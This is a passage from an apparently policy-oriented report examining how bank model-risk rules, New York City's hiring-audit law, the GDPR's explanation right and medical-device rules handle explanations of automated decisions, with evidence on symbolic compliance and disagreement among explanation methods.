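Adverse action notices explain models to outsiders, while separate guidance addresses whether banks understand their own models. The best-known is SR 11-7, the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. It covered any quantitative model, from credit scores to forecasts of trading losses.

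SR 11-7 was built on "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the competence to find a model's faults, an incentive to report them and enough influence to get the model changed. The staff who validated a model were generally to have no part in building it and no stake in whether it passed. They were to examine the evidence behind the model's design, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked.

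Little of this depended on a particular method, and explanations rarely get a check like the comparison with outcomes. A credit model predicts that some share of a group of borrowers will default, and a few years later the bank can count the actual defaults, a number that presentation can't change. Strathern's complaint about audit applies more to the documentation requirement, because a bank can produce a thick file about a model that few people there understand.

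On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the comparison of model outputs with actual outcomes, but it drops the annual review and lets the timing of reviews depend on the model. The regulators expect it to matter mostly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and AI agents because they considered them too new and fast-changing.

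Banks have traditionally judged whether a model's design is sound by examining the theory behind it. Where that isn't practical, the new guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggests other assessments, such as "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. It doesn't specify which measures to use or how good the results should be, so a bank could use a SHAP report in place of a theoretical justification.

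But banks are under little pressure to produce a flattering report, because ignoring the guidance has no direct consequences. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says supervisors won't criticize banks for non-compliance, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. Banks therefore also have less reason to pay for a validator who might find something wrong. When it issued this guidance, the OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

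Regulators are still interested in the subject. An OCC report this year listed a lack of explainability among the challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), and the agencies announced a request for information about banks' use of AI. On November 4 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate that use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework covers credit decisions but doesn't set expectations for banks. The advocacy group Better Markets complained that the framework ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation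 for every such refusal and independent audits of lending models.

### When banks measured their own risk

Rules on bank capital provide the closest thing to a measured test of the whole prediction. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Under the older rules, the amount depended on broad categories of borrower. Basel II, an international agreement that Germany adopted in 2007, let banks with approved models use their own estimates of each borrower's chance of default. The idea was that banks knew their borrowers best and that riskier loans should require more capital.

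A bank saves money by estimating a lower risk of default, because it then needs less capital. Suppose a bank has €100 million of loans to companies, with an average of two and a half years to run, and would lose 45% of a loan in a default. Under the Basel II formula, it needs about €9.2 million of capital if it estimates a 2% chance of default within a year. If it understates that risk as 1%, it needs about €7.4 million, or about a fifth less.

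Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the result in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022; earlier version 2016), using German data on individual loans. German banks moved their loans to the new approach in stages, so the economists could compare loans for which the bank's own estimate determined capital with loans still under the old rules.

In the 2016 version, the default rates that banks estimated for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money, yet they required less capital. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans. In the 2022 version, Behn and colleagues reported that banks with more to gain from understating risk did so more. Large banks, which could afford to build models, gained at the expense of smaller ones.

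The shortfall, the higher losses and the higher interest rates were measured, but the claim that banks understated the risk on purpose is an inference, and there are innocent explanations. Banks began using the models just before the financial crisis, so they had estimated risk partly from calmer years. This would explain why defaults exceeded the estimates overall, but it doesn't explain as well why loans under the new approach did worse than other loans at the same time. The loans that banks moved to the new approach first may have been of a different kind from the rest. The models may also have been immature, though honest mistakes shouldn't be larger at the banks that profit most from understating risk.

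The interest rates are the most telling evidence. The banks priced those loans as riskier than their official estimates, which suggests that they knew more about the risk than they reported. This is not proof, because the price of a loan also reflects competition and the lender's costs. A bank could also have produced the pattern without falsifying a number, by submitting whichever of several defensible models required the least capital.

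Several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates its risk separately. In a 2018 study of American banks, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than other banks for the same loan. This rules out one innocent explanation for the lower estimates, that the banks were lending to different borrowers. Banks short of capital also have a clear motive to report lower risk.

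The designers of Basel II had tried to prevent this by requiring banks to use their risk estimates in their own lending and management, not just in reports to the regulator, so that bad estimates would hurt the bank. A similar rule for AI would make developers rely on the interpretability evidence they submit. The German interest rates suggest that such a rule can fail if a firm can supplement the official number with private knowledge when making its own decisions.

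Defaults eventually reveal the errors in the banks' estimates, an advantage that most interpretability evidence lacks. Regulators did act on those errors. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement depends, below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. Between 2016 and 2021, European Central Bank inspectors examined models at 65 large banks and reported more than 5,000 deficiencies. The corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion. By then, some German banks had been using their own estimates for fourteen years.

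## Explanation and audit duties in hiring, data protection and medicine

Bank regulators could check risk estimates against later defaults, but most other fields have no outcome as easy to count. An employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job, and a patient may never learn that a missed diagnosis came from software. To address this, New York City makes employers publish statistics about their hiring software, European law gives people a right to an explanation, and American regulators of medical devices mostly ask for evidence that a product works.

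### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias, and must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

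The audit compares how the tool treats different groups. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the share for the most favored group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 satisfies Local Law 144 by publishing that number, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

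An employer can publish a complete audit without knowing why the software rejects anyone, and a rejected applicant who reads it won't learn why she was turned down. The law is still useful evidence about compliance, because it made companies pay outsiders to measure a commercial algorithm and publish the result. An impact ratio is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder, so if companies can produce uninformative impact ratios, a rule on interpretability will probably have the same problem.

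### Employers that published nothing

In the fall of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, including 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

These numbers don't prove that any employer broke the law. Where no audit was found, the employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have sent its notices by email, posted the documents somewhere obscure, or finished an audit and kept it private. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the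 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Many employers can truthfully give that reply because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Suppose two companies use the same software to score applicants. One gives the score 50% of the weight, an interview 30% and a work sample 20%, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and the interview 40% each and the work sample 20%. It doesn't need an audit if it never uses the score to overrule another conclusion, even though the software may reject the same people. A company could also change its weights on paper to avoid the audit.

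An employer with a bad result has another reason not to publish it, because federal investigators and applicants who might sue could use a ratio of 0.6 against it. Breaking the city's law costs $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the city notices a missing audit and imposes that maximum, and that publishing the audit adds a 5% chance of paying $365,000, the amount for which iTutorGroup settled a federal age discrimination case over its hiring software in 2023. The expected cost is then about $5,500 for hiding the audit and about $18,000 for publishing it. These probabilities are invented, but if enforcement is weak enough, a lawyer could reasonably advise a client to break the law.

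Some employers seem to have kept audits from the public. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. This fits Lambin and Raizonville's model, in which a firm may prefer to stay opaque when openness would help the auditor.

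The law may also have discouraged employers from using the tools at all. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers that avoided them even though the city had brought no enforcement actions. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Avoiding the tools reduces discrimination only if the people who screen applicants instead are less biased than the software, and nobody has to audit those people.

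### What the published audits measured

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers hid their bad results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and all their combinations, so a few low ratios can be spread over many audits. Even so, about half of the audits in this second set included a ratio that a plaintiff might use as evidence, which counts against the idea that employers publish only flattering results.

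The larger problem is that many of the numbers provide little information about the tool. If an employer doesn't have enough real data, the rules let the auditor use "test data" instead, as 16% of the audit reports did. In some audits, the test data included applicant scores from a random number generator. Because random scores don't favor any group, about half of every group will score above the median and every impact ratio will be close to 1, whatever the tool does to real applicants. Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. These results are as uninformative as the high scores that researchers got when they explained networks with random parameters, but a company could publish them to satisfy a law.

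Real data had its own gaps. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *a* people from a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* more applicants didn't state their group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

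The lower limit applies if all the unidentified applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit applies if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, if there were also 20 unidentified applicants, the women's true rate could be anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120. Their impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.67 to 1, although the audit would report 0.8.

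Where the audits gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The calculation relies on a deliberately extreme assumption, since the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When Gerchick and colleagues instead spread them across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors also have a lot of freedom over method. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An auditor may leave out certain periods of past data if the audit discloses the omission. The rules also let employers pool data with other companies that use the same tool. Employers set different cutoffs, so a pooled audit may not show how the tool affects applicants to any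 one employer. Readers of the published audits often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. All the tools it audited may have met its standards, or clients may have withheld failed audits, but in either case an applicant can't learn much from a pass.

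### New York's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and at first it mostly waited for complaints. That was unlikely to work because an applicant usually can't tell whether software scored her, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring tools that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

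The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. So most of these problems were visible to anyone who knew what to look for, and the companies didn't have to outwit the department for it to miss them.

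The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It has since gained money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency under Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The agency has a new Research and Analytics Division, and Levine has taken an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. More analysts would help the agency catch random scores and missing data, but they would have no posted results to check from an employer that decides its tool is outside the law.

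### The European right to an explanation

Unlike Local Law 144, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organization makes an important decision about them solely by automated means. For years, it was unclear exactly what this phrase required. The leading ruling on it is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

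A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. This contradicted the assessment behind the refusal, so the explanation is very unlikely to have been faithful.

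The phrase "equal weighting" would have been nearly useless even if it had been true. Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 on four facts, averages the scores, and requires at least 50. One applicant gets 80, 70, 20 for her address and 10 for her age, which averages 45. Her neighbor gets the same scores except 50 for age, which averages 55. The lender can truthfully tell both of them that it weighted the facts equally, though it rejected one and accepted the other. A simple way for a regulator to test for formulaic explanations would be to check whether the same words would be true of someone who got the opposite decision.

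The court held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people couldn't understand them. A company also can't refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated to explain. In effect, the court requires explanations to be both faithful and readable.

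The court thought it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the example, the lender could tell the applicant that an address score of 40 would have brought her up to 50. This is much better than "equal weighting", because she can argue with it or check whether her address is right. The ruling makes uninformative answers harder to defend. But an age score of 30 would also have brought her up to 50, so the lender can mention whichever fact suits it, as Bordt and colleagues warned.

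The customer also can't easily find out whether the answer is true. An expert appointed by a Vienna court had proposed giving her the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. With these, she or a helper could have reproduced her score. The Court of Justice didn't make the list of scores a general requirement. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice held that an Austrian rule that normally let trade secrets defeat such requests conflicts with EU law.

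Bordt and colleagues similarly advise relying on an examiner with access to the model instead of on the explanation itself. Data protection authorities can already demand any information they need. A short explanation for the customer and full access for an examiner could work well together, provided the examiner tests the explanation.

The case suggests that this can take a long time. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in October 2019, and the ruling was final. When the customer tried to have it enforced, the city of Vienna, which was responsible for doing so, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing more since the ruling. The Court of Justice answered the Vienna court's questions in February 2025, more than five years after she won.

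European courts have been stricter than New York about who falls under the law. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender or another company "draws strongly" on it. An agency therefore can't escape the duty just because somebody else formally makes the decision. A company can still argue that it doesn't draw strongly on a score, but a court can reject that argument.

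For a small study, *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Dexe, Franke and colleagues had volunteers in five European countries ask 26 insurance companies how they set premiums. The responses had gaps. Some of these may have been legal, since it isn't always clear that setting a premium is an automated decision covered by the GDPR. Dexe and colleagues also suggested that translations of the law could lead companies to read it differently, because some require the information to be useful and others require it to be significant or relevant. The Court of Justice has since ruled that these meanings complement one another, but the study can't show whether companies' explanations have improved after that ruling.

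### Explanations for doctors

A convincing but false explanation can do more harm in medicine, because a doctor may act on it within minutes. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that doctors shouldn't rely on post-hoc explanations when treating individual patients.

Suppose software reports that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia and displays a heat map with a bright patch over the lower left lung. The patch marks only a location. The software may have responded to cloudy tissue there, the edge of the heart, or a texture that came from the X-ray machine. The doctor sees the cloudy tissue and concludes that the software detected it too, because that is the reason she would have had herself. The map is therefore most convincing when she already agrees with the diagnosis.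 Ghassemi and colleagues recommended that hospitals rely on thorough testing of the software on different groups of patients.

A later experiment, published by Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, mostly supports them. In it, 457 American clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute breathing failure in invented patients. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Each clinician then saw predictions from an ordinary AI model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also got heat maps.

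| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps might have helped clinicians notice a problem with the biased model, but the maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. A regulator who required heat maps as protection against biased software would have gained very little. The clinicians were answering an online survey rather than treating real patients, and many had probably had little practice reading heat maps, so training might improve the result.

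The best reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that explanations can reveal faults across many patients even if they fail for one. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed this in 2021 with software for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their explanations suggested that the models relied partly on features such as text markers at the edges of the images, which differed between the hospitals that had supplied the positive and negative cases. Tests at other hospitals confirmed that the models did much worse there. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that developers and auditors can use explanations this way. Cynthia Rudin had proposed another answer in 2019, which is to use models simple enough to need no post-hoc explanation. That may work for a risk score based on a few test results, but reading X-rays with such a model is much harder.

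An accurate finding about a model's internals doesn't necessarily protect patients. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) oppose making interpretability the deciding condition for deployment. They cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, which found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations and how well the model's output reflected them. A developer could truthfully report that its model represents a dangerous drug interaction even though the model fails to warn anyone about it.

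### What medical regulators ask for

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally doesn't require an explanation of how a diagnostic model works internally. It assesses whether the device is safe and effective for its intended use, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. The agencies want users to have information about a device's purpose, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked developers to describe their data, test performance in relevant patient groups, and consider how they would monitor the device after release.

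An explanation can keep some software from being regulated as a medical device. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals isn't a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on the software. This exception doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images. For products that might qualify, a readable explanation can save a developer the cost of FDA review, which is a strong reason to make explanations plausible. A list of reasons that looks reviewable but doesn't reflect what the model computed would be the kind of evidence the prediction is about. The incentive alone isn't evidence that developers have acted on it.

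Monitoring a device after release would catch errors that no explanation reveals. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, which covered 692 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and 2023. Only 9.0% of the devices' documents contained a prospective post-market surveillance study, meaning a planned study that follows a device's performance once hospitals use it. Fewer than half (46.1%) contained detailed results of performance tests.

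The 9.0% doesn't measure compliance with a rule, mainly because the FDA doesn't require a surveillance study for every device. The review also examined public documents, and a manufacturer may monitor its device without mentioning it there. Manufacturers do have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but a hospital may not realize that the software contributed to a missed tumor.

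### Empty answers and their causes

These rules differ in what they demand, in who can check the answer, and in what happens to a company whose answer is empty.

| | Hiring in New York | EU data protection | Medical devices in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must provide | Yearly bias statistics and a notice | An intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied | Mainly evidence that the device is safe and works |
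| Who can check it | Anyone can read the summary, but only the auditor sees the data | The person sees the explanation, and an authority or court can demand the details | The FDA sees the full application, and the public sees a summary |
| Penalty for an empty answer | $500–$1,500 a day for a missing audit, but nothing for an uninformative one that follows the rules | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher | Refusal or delay of authorization, but no fixed fine for a poor explanation |

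The size of a fine seems to matter less than the chance of being fined. The GDPR allows fines large enough to worry any company, yet the Austrian customer waited more than five years for an explanation she had already won in court.

Few of the failures are clear cases of gaming, in which a company satisfies the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. The audits based on random scores come closest, although an auditor with no real data may have thought this was acceptable. Adjusting how much weight a tool gets to stay outside the law would also be gaming, and New York's rules make that easy, but nobody outside the company can see how often it happens. Employers that paid for a required audit and hid it were breaking the law rather than gaming it. So was Dun & Bradstreet, according to the Austrian court. The misrouted calls and the overlooked defects in New York were failures of enforcement,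 as was Vienna's refusal to act on a final judgment. Surveillance studies of medical devices are missing mostly because there is no duty to do them.

This distinction matters for rules on interpretability evidence because a better metric wouldn't have fixed most of these problems. Wright and colleagues suggest defining the law's scope by what a tool is for, so that an employer can't escape the law by describing its hiring process differently. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to the agency, which would keep old and new versions in one public place. Under either proposal, employers would still fear giving their opponents evidence to use in court. A city could promise that published audits won't lead to lawsuits, but then an employer with a discriminatory tool could gain immunity by publishing an audit. The European approach of showing sensitive details only to an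 authority or a court avoids this, but it works only if that authority has the staff and the will to examine them.

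## Studies of practitioners and of research priorities

Symbolic compliance means adopting the documents and procedures a rule calls for without achieving the rule's purpose. A company can do this without hiding anything or changing a number. It opens an office, writes a policy and trains its staff, and everyone involved, including the judge, accepts this as compliance. Sociologists have studied symbolic compliance for decades in American employment law, where employers often believed in their own procedures.

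### Procedures that courts accepted as proof

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but Congress didn't clearly define discrimination. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in a 1992 article that employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure compliance. The podcast Talking About Organizations summarizes the article in *Organizations and Law*. Her earlier study of 52 organizations, *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), found that the civil rights laws had made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate. Employers expanded due process at work in response, for instance by creating formal ways to file a grievance.

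Judges then began to treat such procedures as evidence that an employer didn't discriminate. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges did this more often over time. They were most likely to do it when the employee had little power or the case depended on something that couldn't be observed directly, such as the employer's intent. A model's reasons are also hard to observe, so a regulator may be tempted to accept the existence of an interpretability team as evidence that the company understands its model.

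Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to study who won. They counted a judge as deferring to a procedure if the judge relied on it without checking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. In a 1984 case, an appeals court held it against a dismissed hospital employee that he hadn't used the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. The court also accepted that he had lost his job in a "reduction in force", although he was the only person dismissed. In another case, a company had instructed employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, but the supervisor was the alleged harasser. The judge acknowledged this flaw in the policy and still counted the policy in the company's favor.

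Other judges did check, as in the case of a power company that refused to promote a woman because of its rule against nepotism. The court looked at how the company had applied the rule and found that it had made exceptions for many men whose wives worked there, and that promoting her wouldn't have broken the rule anyway. This is much like an examiner testing an explanation on cases the company didn't choose. On average, judges deferred to 0.40 procedures per opinion and scrutinized 0.42, so they checked only about half of the procedures that figured in their reasoning. Even minimal scrutiny counted as a check.

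Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. The effect was stronger for liberal judges, who otherwise ruled for employees more often, so regulators who sympathize with the people a law protects may still defer. But causation could run the other way, since a judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned the grievance procedure as a convenient reason. The researchers controlled for the type of claim, the judge's politics and other factors, but statistics on written opinions can't fully rule this out.

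Some procedures did work, according to a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly that Krieger and colleagues cite. It found that more women and minorities became managers at companies that had concrete goals and timetables and would be held accountable for them, while diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs had little effect. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on Edelman's later book, raises the question of what conditions might make symbolic procedures effective. The 2006 study suggests that one condition is a result that outsiders can count. Interpretability has few such results. One is the number of planted behaviors that a team finds in a blind test.

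Since the early 1980s, audits have spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, attributes this spread to political demands for accountability and control. Like Strathern, he argues that auditors often check an organization's systems instead of its work, because the systems produce records. An auditor of an AI company could likewise confirm in an afternoon that the company has a procedure for reviewing interpretability findings, but might need months to learn whether the findings are right.

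Power's account is broader than Edelman's and harder to test. Josephine Maltby titled her critique *There is no such thing as audit society*, though she granted that his ideas had been extraordinarily successful. Others complained that he hadn't explained how the effects of auditing persist. Power (2024) answers in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* with a model in which the audit trail, the record kept for auditors, shapes the organization. Edelman's work is the better evidence for predictions about AI companies because she and her colleagues counted how often judges accepted a procedure without checking it.

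### Seven drafts of an explanation rule

Employment law was vague, and a more carefully written rule might leave less room for empty compliance. Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024) tried to write one in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*. They had reasons to be wary of existing regulatory models. Critics of the Common Criteria, a standard for certifying software security, complain that it emphasizes documents over testing and is inflexible toward newer evidence such as mathematical verification. These complaints are close to the prediction that compliance would produce a fixed toolkit.

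The main participants were two undergraduates about to start their final year. One studied sociology and wrote the rules, and the other studied computer science and tried to comply with them. A doctoral student and a professor advised each of them. After a week of background reading, they spent seven weeks in a cycle of drafting, complying, discussing and revising. The computer science student wrote explanations for models that predicted outcomes such as sepsis, breast cancer or loan defaults. She often also built a deliberately bad model or explanation and argued that it met the rule.

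For one of these, she trained a model on unbalanced data to predict sepsis, which biased its predictions. She explained that sepsis is more common in older people, so the model relied heavily on age for anyone over 50 and gave it little importance for anyone younger. The explanation sounded medical, but the pattern came from a fault in the data. The policy side sensed that something was wrong, and their questions exposed the bias.

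Several early wordings failed even when she was trying to comply:

| Wording | What went wrong | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| State the tool's "general functional nature" in plain language | The engineering side named the model and didn't know what else to add | Specific questions about how the tool decides and when not to rely on it, with examples |
| Give the tool's "confidence" | The word could refer to several different scores | First "industry best practices", which nobody could pin down, then no such requirement |
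| Use non-technical language | Nobody could tell what was too technical | An eighth-grade reading level |
| Use at most three lines of 12-point type | There was too little room for an adequate explanation, and none for most charts | No limit, which made explanations longer but clearer |

The best drafts stated what the explanation was for and who would read it. A loan officer deciding whether to trust a prediction needs different information from a rejected applicant. The first drafts focused on data and protected traits, which were familiar from public debate, and the policy student didn't ask until week five how people would understand a decision in their own case.

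In week six the team realized that a reading level doesn't show whether anybody understands the text, and that a company would have to test its explanations on people. The week-seven draft still didn't require such tests, which Nahar and colleagues list as a weakness. The tests also wouldn't show whether an explanation is faithful, since people can understand a false one. The policy side preferred one explanation of a heart disease prediction because it listed cholesterol, which a patient can change, along with age and sex. That is a good reason to find the explanation useful, but it doesn't make it true.

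In the experiment, two inexperienced people closed loopholes encouragingly quickly when one of them was trying to find them. The result is less informative about companies, because the two sides met twice a week and wanted the rule to succeed, and nobody's product depended on the outcome. The policy side also tended to notice explanations that were evasive, rambling, abruptly short or crowded with graphs, which are faults a company with a good editor would avoid.

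### Grading developers on compliance

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), much the same team, tested a rule on more people. They analyzed the work of 194 graduate students, most of whom had some experience in data science or software engineering. The students had to explain a device that uses photographs of the eye to screen for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. Each spent about eight hours on two explanations, one of the device in general and one of a single patient's result.

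In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy and assessed their own compliance. Some versions were a single sentence and others a detailed list, and they stated different purposes or none. Neither the level of detail nor the stated purpose made much difference. In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy, and part of their grade depended on following it.

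Compliance rose for almost every requirement the researchers checked, but the explanations remained poor. Among explanations of individual results, 87.7% required machine learning expertise to understand in the first experiment and 85.7% in the second. One student printed the SHAP scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another attributed the diagnosis to "image_embedding_973", an internal variable that would mean nothing to a patient. Students also commonly described the model without saying how it fits into a patient's care. The grading did help with this fault, because having to write about limits and harms made students think about more than the model.

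This is close to the comparison needed to test the prediction, between people who are rewarded for compliance and people who aren't. The official measure improved a good deal and the quality of the explanations only a little, but under a strong version of Goodhart's law quality would have fallen. The comparison has flaws. The two groups took the course in different semesters, and only the second was told whom to write for. The researchers, rather than nurses or patients, judged the results, and they focused more on whether readers could use the explanations than on whether the explanations were faithful.

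Most of these students didn't know how to write for a patient. Few seem to have been gaming the rule, though many claimed to have complied when they clearly hadn't. Even with grades at stake, only 47.1% gave users a way to report misuse or harm, and only 20% stated what personal data the device had used. Only four explanations of individual results in the study met the eighth-grade reading level. A heavier penalty would probably not have helped, because the students lacked training and access to patients. Companies in aviation and medical devices rely on specialists and consultants to turn rules into practice.

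One student argued that engineers should spend their time on "actual systems" instead of documentation, a first-hand description of the predicted loss of effort. But this documentation was for patients, who need it, so some of the time engineers resent losing may be well spent.

### When explanation methods disagree

Earlier experiments showed how much freedom a team has to pick a flattering explanation. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked how practitioners choose among explanation methods. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed at American technology and finance companies, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most looked at the top five to ten inputs, so they considered two methods to disagree if they listed different inputs, ranked them differently,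 or differed on whether an input counted for or against the decision.

The researchers turned these answers into measures. If *A* and *B* are the sets of the *k* most important inputs according to two methods, then

feature agreement = |*A* ∩ *B*| / *k*

Suppose two methods each name five reasons for a refused loan and have three in common. Their feature agreement is 3/5 = 0.6. If only one of the shared reasons has the same rank in both lists, their rank agreement, a stricter measure, is 1/5 = 0.2.

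They applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One was COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records with only seven inputs. Feature agreement among the top five inputs was necessarily fairly high there, because any two sets of five chosen from seven share at least three. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.6, and random lists would average about 0.71. On news articles, where each word is an input, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of the picture, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings. Two other methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

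So explanations don't always disagree, and a regulator can't assume that a company has conflicting ones to choose from. But disagreement seems to increase with more inputs and more complex models. The study included nothing like frontier models, which have far more inputs and are far more complex.

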